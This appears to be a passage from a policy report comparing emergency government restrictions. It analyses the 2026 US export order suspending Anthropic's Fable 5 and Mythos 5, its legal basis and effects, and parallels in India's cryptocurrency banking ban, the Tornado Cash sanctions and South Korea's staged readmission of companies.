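| Choice | Cost of the restriction per day | Harm remaining per day if the danger is real | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100p |
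| Narrow restriction | 2 | 40 | 2 + 40p |
| Broad ban | 10 | 10 | 10 + 10p |

If both restrictions last equally long, the broad ban is better when

10 + 10p < 2 + 40p

8 < 30p

p > 0.27 (approximately)

The narrow restriction beats doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.03, so it is the best choice for probabilities between 3 and 27 percent.

But the two may not last equally long. Suppose the restriction ends when the developer has repaired the model, and that the broad ban slows the repair by shutting out some of the engineers who would do it. If the broad ban lasts 18 days and the narrow one 10, the broad ban is better when

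18(10 + 10p) < 10(2 + 40p)

180 + 180p < 20 + 400p

160 < 220p

p > 0.73 (approximately)

Eight extra days raise the probability needed to justify the policy from about one in four to almost three in four. The restriction could also save time, since a developer that is losing all its sales has a strong reason to hurry. The table gives the threshold under several assumptions.

| Assumption | The broad ban is better if p exceeds |
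|---|---|
| Both last 10 days | 0.27 |
| Broad 18 days, narrow 10 | 0.73 |
| Broad 10 days, narrow 18 | 0.10 |
| Broad 18 days, narrow 10, harm of 1,000 a day | 0.07 |
| Broad 21 days or more, narrow 10 | Never |

An official can estimate some of these inputs much better than others. The developer can report its customers and revenue within hours, although it has a reason to exaggerate the cost of a ban. Engineers can guess how long a technical repair will take but not how long the negotiations will last. How much harm each restriction prevents depends largely on whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tests on other models, such as those Anthropic ran in June, can begin to show this within days. They also improve the estimate of p, and the official needs to know only which side of the threshold p is on. The size of the harm is hardest to estimate because there is no record of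 such rare catastrophes to learn from, and a tenfold change in that estimate moves the threshold tenfold.

Testing quickly is therefore very valuable. Suppose a two-day test will settle whether the danger is real, and the official can then switch to the right policy without loss. The two plans then differ only in the first two days. The threshold is still 0.27, but a needless broad ban wastes 16 units more than a needless narrow one, instead of 80 more over ten days.

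The assumption that switching costs nothing is the weak point. Let K be the lasting damage from a broad ban, such as customers who never come back. Let M be the lasting damage that the broad ban would prevent in those two days if the danger is real, over and above the daily harm. The broad ban is then better when

20 + 20p + K < 4 + 80p + Mp

p > (16 + K) / (60 + M)

The threshold rises to 0.60 if K is 20 and M is zero, and falls to 0.10 if K is zero and M is 100. The option argument for a broad restriction depends on M being large and K being small.

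### How reversible a broad restriction is

The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 gives some evidence about K. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access hundreds of AI models. Anthropic's share of the traffic was 19.1 percent in the week before Fable 5 came out, 20.7 percent in the week of the release and 17.6 percent in the last full week of the shutdown. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, helped raise its developer's share from zero to 6.7 percent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

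That is plausible but hard to prove. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the Chinese company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic cut off access. By the blog's figures, GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable 5, so it would probably have won customers anyway. Measuring from the release week also exaggerates Anthropic's loss, which was only 1.5 percentage points when measured from the week before. OpenRouter's users can also switch models more easily than a bank that has built its software around one. On the other hand, Gartner, a research firm, noted that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, which limited the immediate effect on organisations. A ban on a product that companies had used for a year would do more damage.

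Fable 5 sold poorly after its return, but the ban may have had little to do with it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a Financial Times article from August 2026, describes businesses trying to cut AI spending. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, launched in late July, had already overtaken Fable in business spending.

The loss of trust may last longer than the loss of sales. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said the order was the first in which a government had told a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Triolo expected companies and governments to reconsider which models they build on. Zhipu's shares rose by over 30 percent on the Monday after the order. Share prices only reflect what investors expect, and the launch accounts for some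 of the rise, but a rival that gains money and customers during a ban keeps them after the ban ends.

Governments also tend to keep powers they have gained. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and by early July the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *Quantitative Analysis*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products at short notice. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and temporary measures in other fields have often lasted longer than the emergencies that prompted them. A broad restriction is therefore reversible for most users, who get the product back within days, but much less reversible for the developer and its relations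 with the state.

### Whether a narrow order can be widened in time

The usual reply is to start with a narrow order and widen it if things get worse. This is mostly practical for a model that people use remotely. On 12 June Anthropic shut out every user within five hours of receiving the letter, so an official who had begun with a narrow order could have made it total the same evening. Officials acted on the argument that a released capability cannot be recalled, but that argument is weaker in this case because the weights never left Anthropic's control, so the release was not permanent.

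Taking a model offline does not recall its output, so an attacker who has already obtained working code for a break-in keeps it. The official also has to notice the misuse before widening the order, and a careful attacker may leave few signs. Starting with a narrow order is therefore reasonable when harm builds up over days and the developer is monitoring its users closely, but it is much riskier when a single afternoon's access would be enough to cause a disaster. Theft of the weights would also remove the option of widening the order.

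Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither kind of order does much, because people already hold copies. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on such models at all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a narrow order stops large cloud companies from offering the model and leaves 90 percent of the harm, while a ban on all use leaves 80 percent. With the same daily costs as before and equal durations, the broad ban beats the narrow order only when

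10 + 80p < 2 + 90p

p > 0.80

Publication of these models can't be reversed, so the case for a broad restriction is strongest just before it. A government that learns of a danger the day before a planned release can delay the release for a week of tests and then decide whether to allow it. If it gets the same evidence a day later, after the model is out, it would do better to spend the week helping likely victims repair their systems.

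## Legal powers that take effect within hours

American agencies usually regulate by publishing a draft rule, collecting comments and issuing a final rule months later, which is too slow for a restriction that must take effect within hours. Five powers let the government act sooner. They differ most in how precisely an official must describe the target, which helps explain why some emergency restrictions are so broad.

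### The five powers compared

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security holds three of the five powers. It controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike earlier export control laws, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The bureau can send an is-informed letter to one company. It can issue an interim final rule, which binds everyone from the day of publication, and take comments afterwards. It can also place an item in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that no other entry on the control list describes.

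The remaining two powers belong to other parts of the government. A national security agency can determine that a type of communications equipment poses an unacceptable risk, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then adds it to the Covered List. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare a national emergency and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

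| Power | Who signs | What the signer must find | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The Commerce Secretary or an export control official | An unacceptable risk that an item will reach a forbidden use or user | The company that receives it |
| Interim final rule | A senior export control official | A security or foreign policy reason | Everyone who handles the items described |
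| 0Y521 listing | The same bureau, once the State and Defense departments agree | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign policy reason | Everyone who exports the item |
| Covered List determination | A national security agency, after which the FCC updates its list | An unacceptable risk to national security | Makers seeking approval for new models |
| Emergency economic powers | The president | An unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad | Everyone under US jurisdiction |

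The powers also differ in how much outsiders can see and challenge.

| Power | Published? | Outside checks | Route to an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | No | Courts, on narrow grounds | An individual licence or a further letter |
| Interim final rule | Yes | Comments after it takes effect; courts, on narrow grounds | Clauses in the rule; individual licences |
| 0Y521 listing | Yes | As for an interim final rule; lapses after a year unless the bureau extends it | Individual licences |
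| Covered List determination | Yes | A federal appeals court | Conditional approval by the Department of War or Homeland Security |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes | Courts and Congress; the president must renew the emergency every year | General or individual licences, mostly from the Treasury |

Courts have little room to review the three export powers because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. People usually use that law to challenge careless or unexplained agency decisions. Without it, a challenger usually has to argue that the official went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

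The letter was the only practical way to restrict an American AI model on a Friday afternoon. The Covered List deals with communications equipment and services. A 0Y521 listing needs the agreement of two other departments and a description that people outside the government can apply. In January 2020, the bureau used the category for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images. It published four technical features, and the control covered only programs that had all four. Writing such a definition for dangerous AI models would have taken much longer than an afternoon.

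Emergency economic powers would have been an even weaker basis for the June order, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Congress has barred the president from using these powers to restrict "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model and its answers. A standing emergency order does cover communications technology, but it was written to deal with imports from foreign adversaries.

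### How a letter becomes broad

Letters are often narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to require licences for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Published restrictions often follow. But the official who drafts a letter decides its scope, and nobody outside the government sees the draft.

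The bureau used letters much more broadly in May 2025, when it wrote to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the leading makers of chip-design software. The companies needed a licence to supply that software to anyone in China, whether the chips were for military or civilian use. The public learned the terms mainly because Cadence and Synopsys had to tell their investors.

The restriction lasted less than six weeks. In early July the department told the companies it had withdrawn the requirement, and they began restoring their Chinese customers' access. *China, US ease export curbs but Trump's Vietnam deal risks blowback* (Sun, 2025) describes the withdrawal as one of several steps that followed trade talks in London. In the same week the department revoked similar letters to two exporters of ethane, a gas used to make plastics. China had been buying about half of America's ethane exports.

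The timing suggests that trade bargaining ended these restrictions, and may have prompted them. Chip-design software has obvious military value, which made it easy to justify some limit on security grounds. A security case for restricting ethane is much harder to see, but the department could still restrict it by letter because it did not have to defend its reasons in public. It also never had to separate dangerous Chinese chip designers from harmless ones, because it restored access for all of them.

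In his letter of June 2026, Lutnick avoided a definition in another way. He named two products instead of specifying which ability made a model dangerous, and at what level. The order was broad because it covered every foreign person. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). An outside reader of a draft would probably have noticed that the order shut out an allied government's safety testers.

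Outsiders found problems with the letter as soon as Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after Anthropic received it. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that day that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. If he was right, the letter may not have legally required the shutdown, but few companies would risk criminal penalties by relying on that reading.

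Other developers had no way to tell whether their own models might be next. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, explains that this matters because a government can restrict a model on either of two grounds: it gives an adversary something new, or it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have the same one. The second ground covers many more models, since nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. It is also easier to administer, because officials do not need to know what every rival model can do. A letter about one company lets officials act without choosing between the two grounds, and Hoefer warns that a series of such letters can become an unwritten rule.

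Publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers repeat it, and explaining how the government learned of a threat could expose a source. These are good reasons to keep the evidence private, but weaker reasons to hide the terms of the restriction. Anthropic's customers needed those terms to know whether the restriction applied to them.

### The chip rule of November 2026

A published rule can take effect almost as quickly. On 16 November 2026 the bureau released an interim final rule on advanced computing chips, the kind that developers use to train and run AI models. It came into force three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two main restrictions:

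- Exporters need a licence to send the chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Exporters also need a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

Both restrictions had exemptions from the start. The licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sales. An American cloud company can equip its data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. The restriction on data centres does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that choose what an online shop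 shows its customers.

The drafters also set a number for "large amounts". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly

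12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

of these chips. Data centres that already supplied more than that to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and some shipments already on their way have 30 days' protection. In June, Anthropic had no such grace period.

Each restriction covers gaps in the other. An American company could use its exemption to fill a data centre in Malaysia and then rent the chips to a Chinese developer, but above the limit it would need a licence under the restriction on data centres. The exemption is still crude, because a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to whether it will divert chips. A Malaysian hospital group may be harmless and still need a licence. It can at least read the rule and object, but it must comply in the meantime.

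The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would replace the previous government's worldwide chip rule, so officials had a year and a half to work on the exemptions. An interim final rule is fast only once officials have written it, so this example is not a fair test of what Lutnick could have written on 12 June.

Publication doesn't guarantee careful drafting either. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

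Governments can also use published rules in bargaining. In September 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies, with immediate effect, to any foreign firm at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, the bureau suspended the rule for a year, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Anyone could read the suspension notice and see when the restriction was due to return, whereas the chip-design companies' customers had depended on what their suppliers chose to disclose.

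### Whether the June order was lawful

Lutnick relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 Act about "emerging and foundational" technologies, and on section 744.22 of the export regulations, which deals with military intelligence services in certain countries. The order also depended on the idea that a foreigner who uses a model remotely receives an export.

Section 4817 gives the government its best textual argument, because Congress expressly allowed interim controls and gave as an example "informing a person that a license is required", which describes an is-informed letter. But the same sentence, as FindLaw reproduces it, limits these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", a process that requires several departments to take part and includes a period for public comment. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office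 of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it.

The government could reply that an interim control is useful only if it comes before a slow process finishes. That is a sensible reading of "interim" but hard to reconcile with "identified". "Interim" could also mean that the control covers the period between identifying a technology and publishing a permanent rule.

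Section 744.22 does not require the same process. It lets the bureau demand a licence for specific exports when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a military intelligence service in a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But Lutnick used a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreigner, including Canadians and Germans.

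The obvious defence of a worldwide requirement is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence service could easily evade a requirement limited to China by opening an account through a front company in Canada. This argument works for some customers in some countries, but it can't justify covering every country. A front company can operate anywhere, including the United States, so if the mere possibility were enough, the list of countries would have no purpose. Mayer Brown know of no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on this provision.

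#### Remote use as an export

The dispute over remote use matters most for AI because it determines whether export law can reach ordinary users at all. For years the bureau held that it could not. In 2009 it advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and further advisory opinions in 2011 and 2014 supported the same general approach to cloud services. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners use software on its American servers without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

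Congress seems to have shared this view. In January 2026 the House passed the still-pending Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Lawmakers would have little need to grant a power the bureau already had, but this is suggestive evidence at most, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt.

Rozenshtein nevertheless called the legal framework for the order "facially plausible". He separated three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Answers might also qualify, because the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition. He was much less sure about access, and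 thought a ban on all foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used.

The Harvard Law Review essay, written with access to the text of Lutnick's letter, is more sceptical. The letter restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help to build, so the argument about answers fits it poorly. The argument about access depends on whether a model's reply counts as a "release" of the model. Users see neither the weights nor the source code, and the bureau explained in 2016 that being able to access a technology does not by itself count as a release.

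The government might cite distillation as a reason to treat a chatbot's answer as a controlled release, but the rule on deemed exports suggests that this reason is weak. In distillation, someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a rival on the answers, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Ordinary software carries a similar risk, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The rule still covers only source code, so it does not treat sharing object code as a controlled release.

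The essay raises another possible defence for Anthropic, that export controls do not apply to software already widely available to the public. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model. But it also creates a problem for the government, because if every answer releases Fable 5, then Anthropic had been releasing it to the public for three days, and the department was arguably trying to control something already published. The argument would not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

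The order probably had a strong legal basis for keeping the weights from Anthropic's foreign employees but a weak one for restricting customers. This is awkward for the government, since the jailbreak was worrying mainly because customers could use it.

In November the bureau took a more cautious approach when it tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. It relied mostly on controlling the chips that go into data centres, and did not declare all remote use to be an export. The same rule removed the control list's only entry for AI model weights, which the previous administration created and nobody ever enforced. An official who wants to restrict a model in an emergency therefore has no more published law to work with than Lutnick had.

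### Oversight and the lawsuit

At the House hearing in July, Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the lack of review by other departments. S&P Global notes that he distinguished letters from export licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments do review. The government could therefore impose the requirement on Anthropic with one signature, while Anthropic's applications to serve its customers under it would have gone to those three departments. The exemption of 26 June avoided that review because Lutnick granted it in another letter.

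Kessler's answer accurately describes how the bureau normally handles letters, and it fits section 744.22, but it does not address section 4817, where Congress did ask for several departments to be involved. He also indicated that the power now supports the voluntary scheme, set up by President Trump's executive order of 2 June, for developers to show new models to the government before release. When a member asked how officials could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", a threat that makes the scheme only partly voluntary.

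Only a court could have settled the legal questions, and one briefly had the chance after Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, the emergency powers act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary halt. Anthropic had more at stake, but also more to lose by angering the department, and did not join the suit.

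Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once its access returned. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. American courts can sometimes decide a case after a short-lived measure has ended, if the government is likely to repeat it before anyone could get a ruling. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay to keep the case going.

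## Cryptocurrency bans: court reversals and staged readmission

Unlike the June order, two cryptocurrency restrictions lasted long enough for courts to rule on them, and the government side lost both times. India's central bank had the power to act but could not justify such a broad restriction, while the US Treasury lacked the power to impose a central part of its ban. In South Korea, the regulator itself began readmitting companies to the market, one class at a time.

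### India's ban on banking for cryptocurrency businesses

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, told every bank and payment company it regulated to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies. Its circular, *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies (VCs)* (2018), covered accounts, loans and transfers of money for buying or selling virtual currencies. It gave banks three months to drop existing customers who dealt in them and contained no exemptions.

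No sudden event prompted the restriction. The central bank had warned the public about virtual currencies three times since 2013, and it later complained that five million Indians were trading them anyway. It had no power to ban the trading, so it restricted the banks. People could still swap one cryptocurrency for another, or use it to pay shopkeepers who accepted it. The businesses that suffered most were the exchanges, online markets where customers trade cryptocurrency for rupees, because they cannot operate without bank accounts. Three exchanges together had about 1.7 million verified users and handled around 50 billion rupees of trades a month.

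The exchanges and their industry association sued, and on 4 March 2020 they won. In the Supreme Court of India's *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020), the judges accepted much of the central bank's case. They agreed that it could act before any harm occurred and that courts should defer to its expertise. But India's constitution protects the right to carry on a trade, so the restriction also had to be proportionate. The judges took a test with four parts from earlier cases:

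1. The measure has a proper purpose.
2. It is rationally connected to that purpose.
3. No less invasive measure would achieve the same thing.
4. The importance of the aim justifies the limit on the right.

They reasoned mostly about the harm the central bank had shown and the alternatives it had considered, and did not work through the four parts in order.

As evidence of harm, the central bank cited a fraud that had cost Indian investors 20 billion rupees, and the use of cryptocurrency for money laundering and terrorism. But it defended the circular as a way to protect banks, so the judges looked for "at least some semblance of any damage" to banks and found none. After watching the industry for five years or more, the central bank could not name a bank that had lost anything by serving an exchange.

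The central bank issued the circular without considering alternatives. It first considered them in September 2019, after the court ordered it to answer the exchanges' proposals, which included identity checks on customers, minimum capital for exchanges, insurance and a shared database for government agencies. The central bank rejected them all, often because another agency would have had to act. The judges chose not to examine those answers closely. They gave more weight to a government committee that had called a ban an extreme tool and drafted a law to license exchanges instead. But the committee later recommended banning private cryptocurrencies, so its earlier opinion was weak support for the ruling.

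IndiaCorpLaw's *Towards a Proportionate Regulatory Framework for Virtual Currencies* calls the court's analysis questionable. The court demanded evidence of damage, but a regulator that may act before harm occurs will often have none to show. The demand was fair to a central bank that had watched the exchanges for years, but an official who has known about a threat for one day would struggle to meet it. A better rule for emergencies would let the official act on a plausible risk at first and require more evidence the longer the restriction lasts.

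A narrow restriction can fail the same test. The Indian judges discussed a British case in which the Treasury barred one Iranian bank, Bank Mellat, from London's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. Britain's Supreme Court struck the order down, by five votes to four on this point, because comparable banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had not explained why it singled out Bank Mellat. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint in June, given its tests on rival models.

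The Indian restriction lasted 23 months and, by the court's account, "almost wiped" the exchanges off the country's industrial map. Some survived by matching buyers with sellers, who then paid each other directly through their banks. Banks also went further than the circular required. One of the companies that sued, Discidium Internet Labs, asked in May 2018 to close its account and withdraw its 120 million rupees. The central bank had never ordered a freeze, but the company's bank was still holding the money when the court ordered it released with interest.

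### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Every payment on Ethereum, the network on which people mostly use it, goes into a public record of the sender's address, the recipient's address and the amount. Addresses carry no names, but anyone who connects one to a person can trace that person's other payments. The mixer breaks the trail in three steps:

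1. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool of deposits of the same size and keeps a secret code.
2. Later, the user proves to the program that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which.
3. The program pays 100 ether to a new address of the user's choice.

If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer with no other clues has a one in five chance of matching a withdrawal to the right deposit. With thousands of depositors, the chance is negligible. Every lawful deposit therefore makes criminals' withdrawals harder to trace.

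The developers gave up control of the pools in 2020, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to change the programs or switch them off.

The Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, six days after thieves robbed a cryptocurrency service and began moving the proceeds through it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) reports that more than $7 billion had been laundered through the mixer since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. The three thefts it names add up to about $560 million, or 8 percent of that total.

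The order barred Americans from any transaction with Tornado Cash unless the Treasury licensed it. This affected people with good reasons for privacy. The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) describes one man who had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers, and another who began using it after someone linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. The opinion also cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering. By that estimate, about 75 percent of the money covered by a ban on all mixers would not have been tied to laundering.

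But the crowd effect makes the figure harder to interpret. If lawful deposits help hide stolen money, driving lawful users away makes laundering harder, and some of the ban's apparent overbreadth helped it work. That does not make the ban fair to the donor, who lost his privacy so that stolen money would be harder to hide.

#### Relief after five weeks

Six users sued on 8 September 2022, a date given in Dechert's *OFAC Sanctions Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). Five days later the Treasury published guidance, which Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022) reprints. It offered limited relief to three groups:

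- People who had deposited money before the ban could apply for an individual licence to withdraw it. The Treasury promised to treat them favourably but asked for the addresses, dates and amounts, so applicants had to reveal the very link they had used the mixer to hide.
- Some people had received tiny sums from the mixer that they had never asked for. They still had a legal duty to report the money, but the Treasury would not make it a priority to punish late reports.
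- Anyone could copy, publish, discuss or teach the program's code, as long as they did not use it for a forbidden transaction.

The guidance on code corrected a misunderstanding that the Treasury could have prevented with one sentence on the first day. None of the relief helped people who wanted to make new private donations. A general licence for lawful users would have been hard to enforce because the mixer hides its users' identities.

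#### Why the Treasury lost

The Treasury used emergency economic powers to block the Tornado Cash pools as "property" in which foreigners had an interest. A trial judge sided with the Treasury in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. The appeals court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Because nobody can keep anyone out of the pools, the court concluded that they are not property.

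The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The judges answered that a contract needs two parties, and a program that nobody controls has no second party. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. The judges regarded the program as a tool for providing a service, not a service itself.

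The American judges called the Treasury's concerns about laundering "undeniably legitimate" but did not weigh them against the harm to lawful users. The Indian judges had instead accepted the regulator's power and asked whether it had used that power proportionately. The American approach gives officials a clearer limit but little guidance on how broad a ban may be. Under this ruling, the Treasury might still block a similar mixer whose developers kept control of it, even if it had many lawful customers. The ruling also gives developers a reason to make a risky program impossible to change, so no one could fix it if it later turned out to be dangerous.

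The Treasury did not appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), and took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) quotes the Treasury's explanation that it "exercised our discretion" because the case raised "novel legal and policy issues". The Treasury also argued that the lawsuit was now pointless. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* describes how the users insisted on a judgment, and in April the trial court issued one barring the Treasury from enforcing the designation.

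The Treasury's sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the mixer's developers, were narrower than its sanctions on the software and lasted longer. In November 2022 the Treasury had explained that it was not sanctioning the mixer's individual founders or developers, according to WorldECR's *OFAC clarifies definition of designated ‘Tornado Cash person’*. It later added Semenov, who stayed on the list after the delisting, as the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes.

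### How far use and laundering fell

Researchers agree that use of Tornado Cash dropped sharply, but not on how far.

| Study | What it measured | Fall after the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed staff report | Transactions on Ethereum | About 72 percent |
| Early study of mixers | Daily deposits | About 83 percent |
| University of Zurich | Weekly deposits and withdrawals on three networks | More than 90 percent within a month |

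The first row comes from *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), the second from *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), and the third from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025).

All three counted lawful and criminal use together, so none shows directly how much laundering stopped. They do allow a rough lower limit. Suppose a quarter of the activity was criminal before the ban, as in the estimate for mixers generally. Of every 1,000 transactions, 250 were then criminal. If total use fell by 90 percent, only 100 transactions remained, so criminal use fell by at least

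(250 − 100) / 250 = 60 percent

even if every lawful user left. If total use fell by 72 percent, 280 transactions remained, and all 250 criminal ones could have been among them. The lowest estimate is therefore compatible with no reduction in laundering at all. Nor did the ban lock the thieves out, since the pools kept running and, as the Fifth Circuit pointed out, North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. By 1 October 2022, 487 addresses had deposited another $62.6 million. That is about $129,000 each on average, so some of the people who ignored the ban were moving large sums.

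The studies also differ on whether enough deposits remained for users to hide among. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances rose above their earlier level in every pool except the largest. Both can be partly right, because one deposit in the 100-ether pool is worth as much as a thousand in the 0.1-ether pool. Users hide among the deposits in their own pool, so the pool-by-pool figures are the better guide to whether the mixer still worked. They suggest that it still worked for small sums but hid large ones less well.

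Legal certainty also seems to have mattered. Specialised firms called builders choose which Ethereum transactions go into each batch, or block. According to Brownworth and colleagues, the share of builders' blocks that included Tornado Cash payments generally rose after the sanctions. Some large builders began excluding those payments only after the trial judge upheld the ban a year later.

Cristodaro and colleagues followed activity until June 2025, three months after the delisting ended the ban, and found at most a limited recovery. A mixer is an extreme case because each user who leaves makes it less useful to the rest. Most products do not lose value this way, but any service that depends on a large user base could have a milder form of this problem.

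### South Korea's return by class

South Korea's government restricted cryptocurrency trading in December 2017, during a speculative boom, because it feared overheating and money laundering. As in India, the restriction on companies worked through the banks. Exchange customers need a bank account in their verified name, and banks did not open these accounts for companies, though individuals could keep trading.

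In February 2025 the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, published an order of return:

1. Law enforcement agencies, which needed to sell cryptocurrency they had seized, had begun receiving accounts in late 2024.
2. Charities, universities and the exchanges themselves could sell their holdings from the first half of 2025.
3. About 3,500 listed companies and registered professional investors, excluding financial firms, would be able to buy and sell on a trial basis from the second half of 2025.
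4. Other companies would wait for further legislation.

The regulator started with organisations that only wanted to sell, such as a university that had received a donation in cryptocurrency. These sellers were unlikely to add to a boom, and their sales gave banks practice in checking corporate customers. The later groups could also buy, so a mistake in admitting them would do more harm. The third step was delayed, and the commission was still drafting the rules in January 2026.

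### What a court can do and a timetable cannot

| | India | Tornado Cash | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until relief | 23 months | 31 months | About seven years for the first class |
| What brought it | A court | A court, then the agency | The regulator's own plan |
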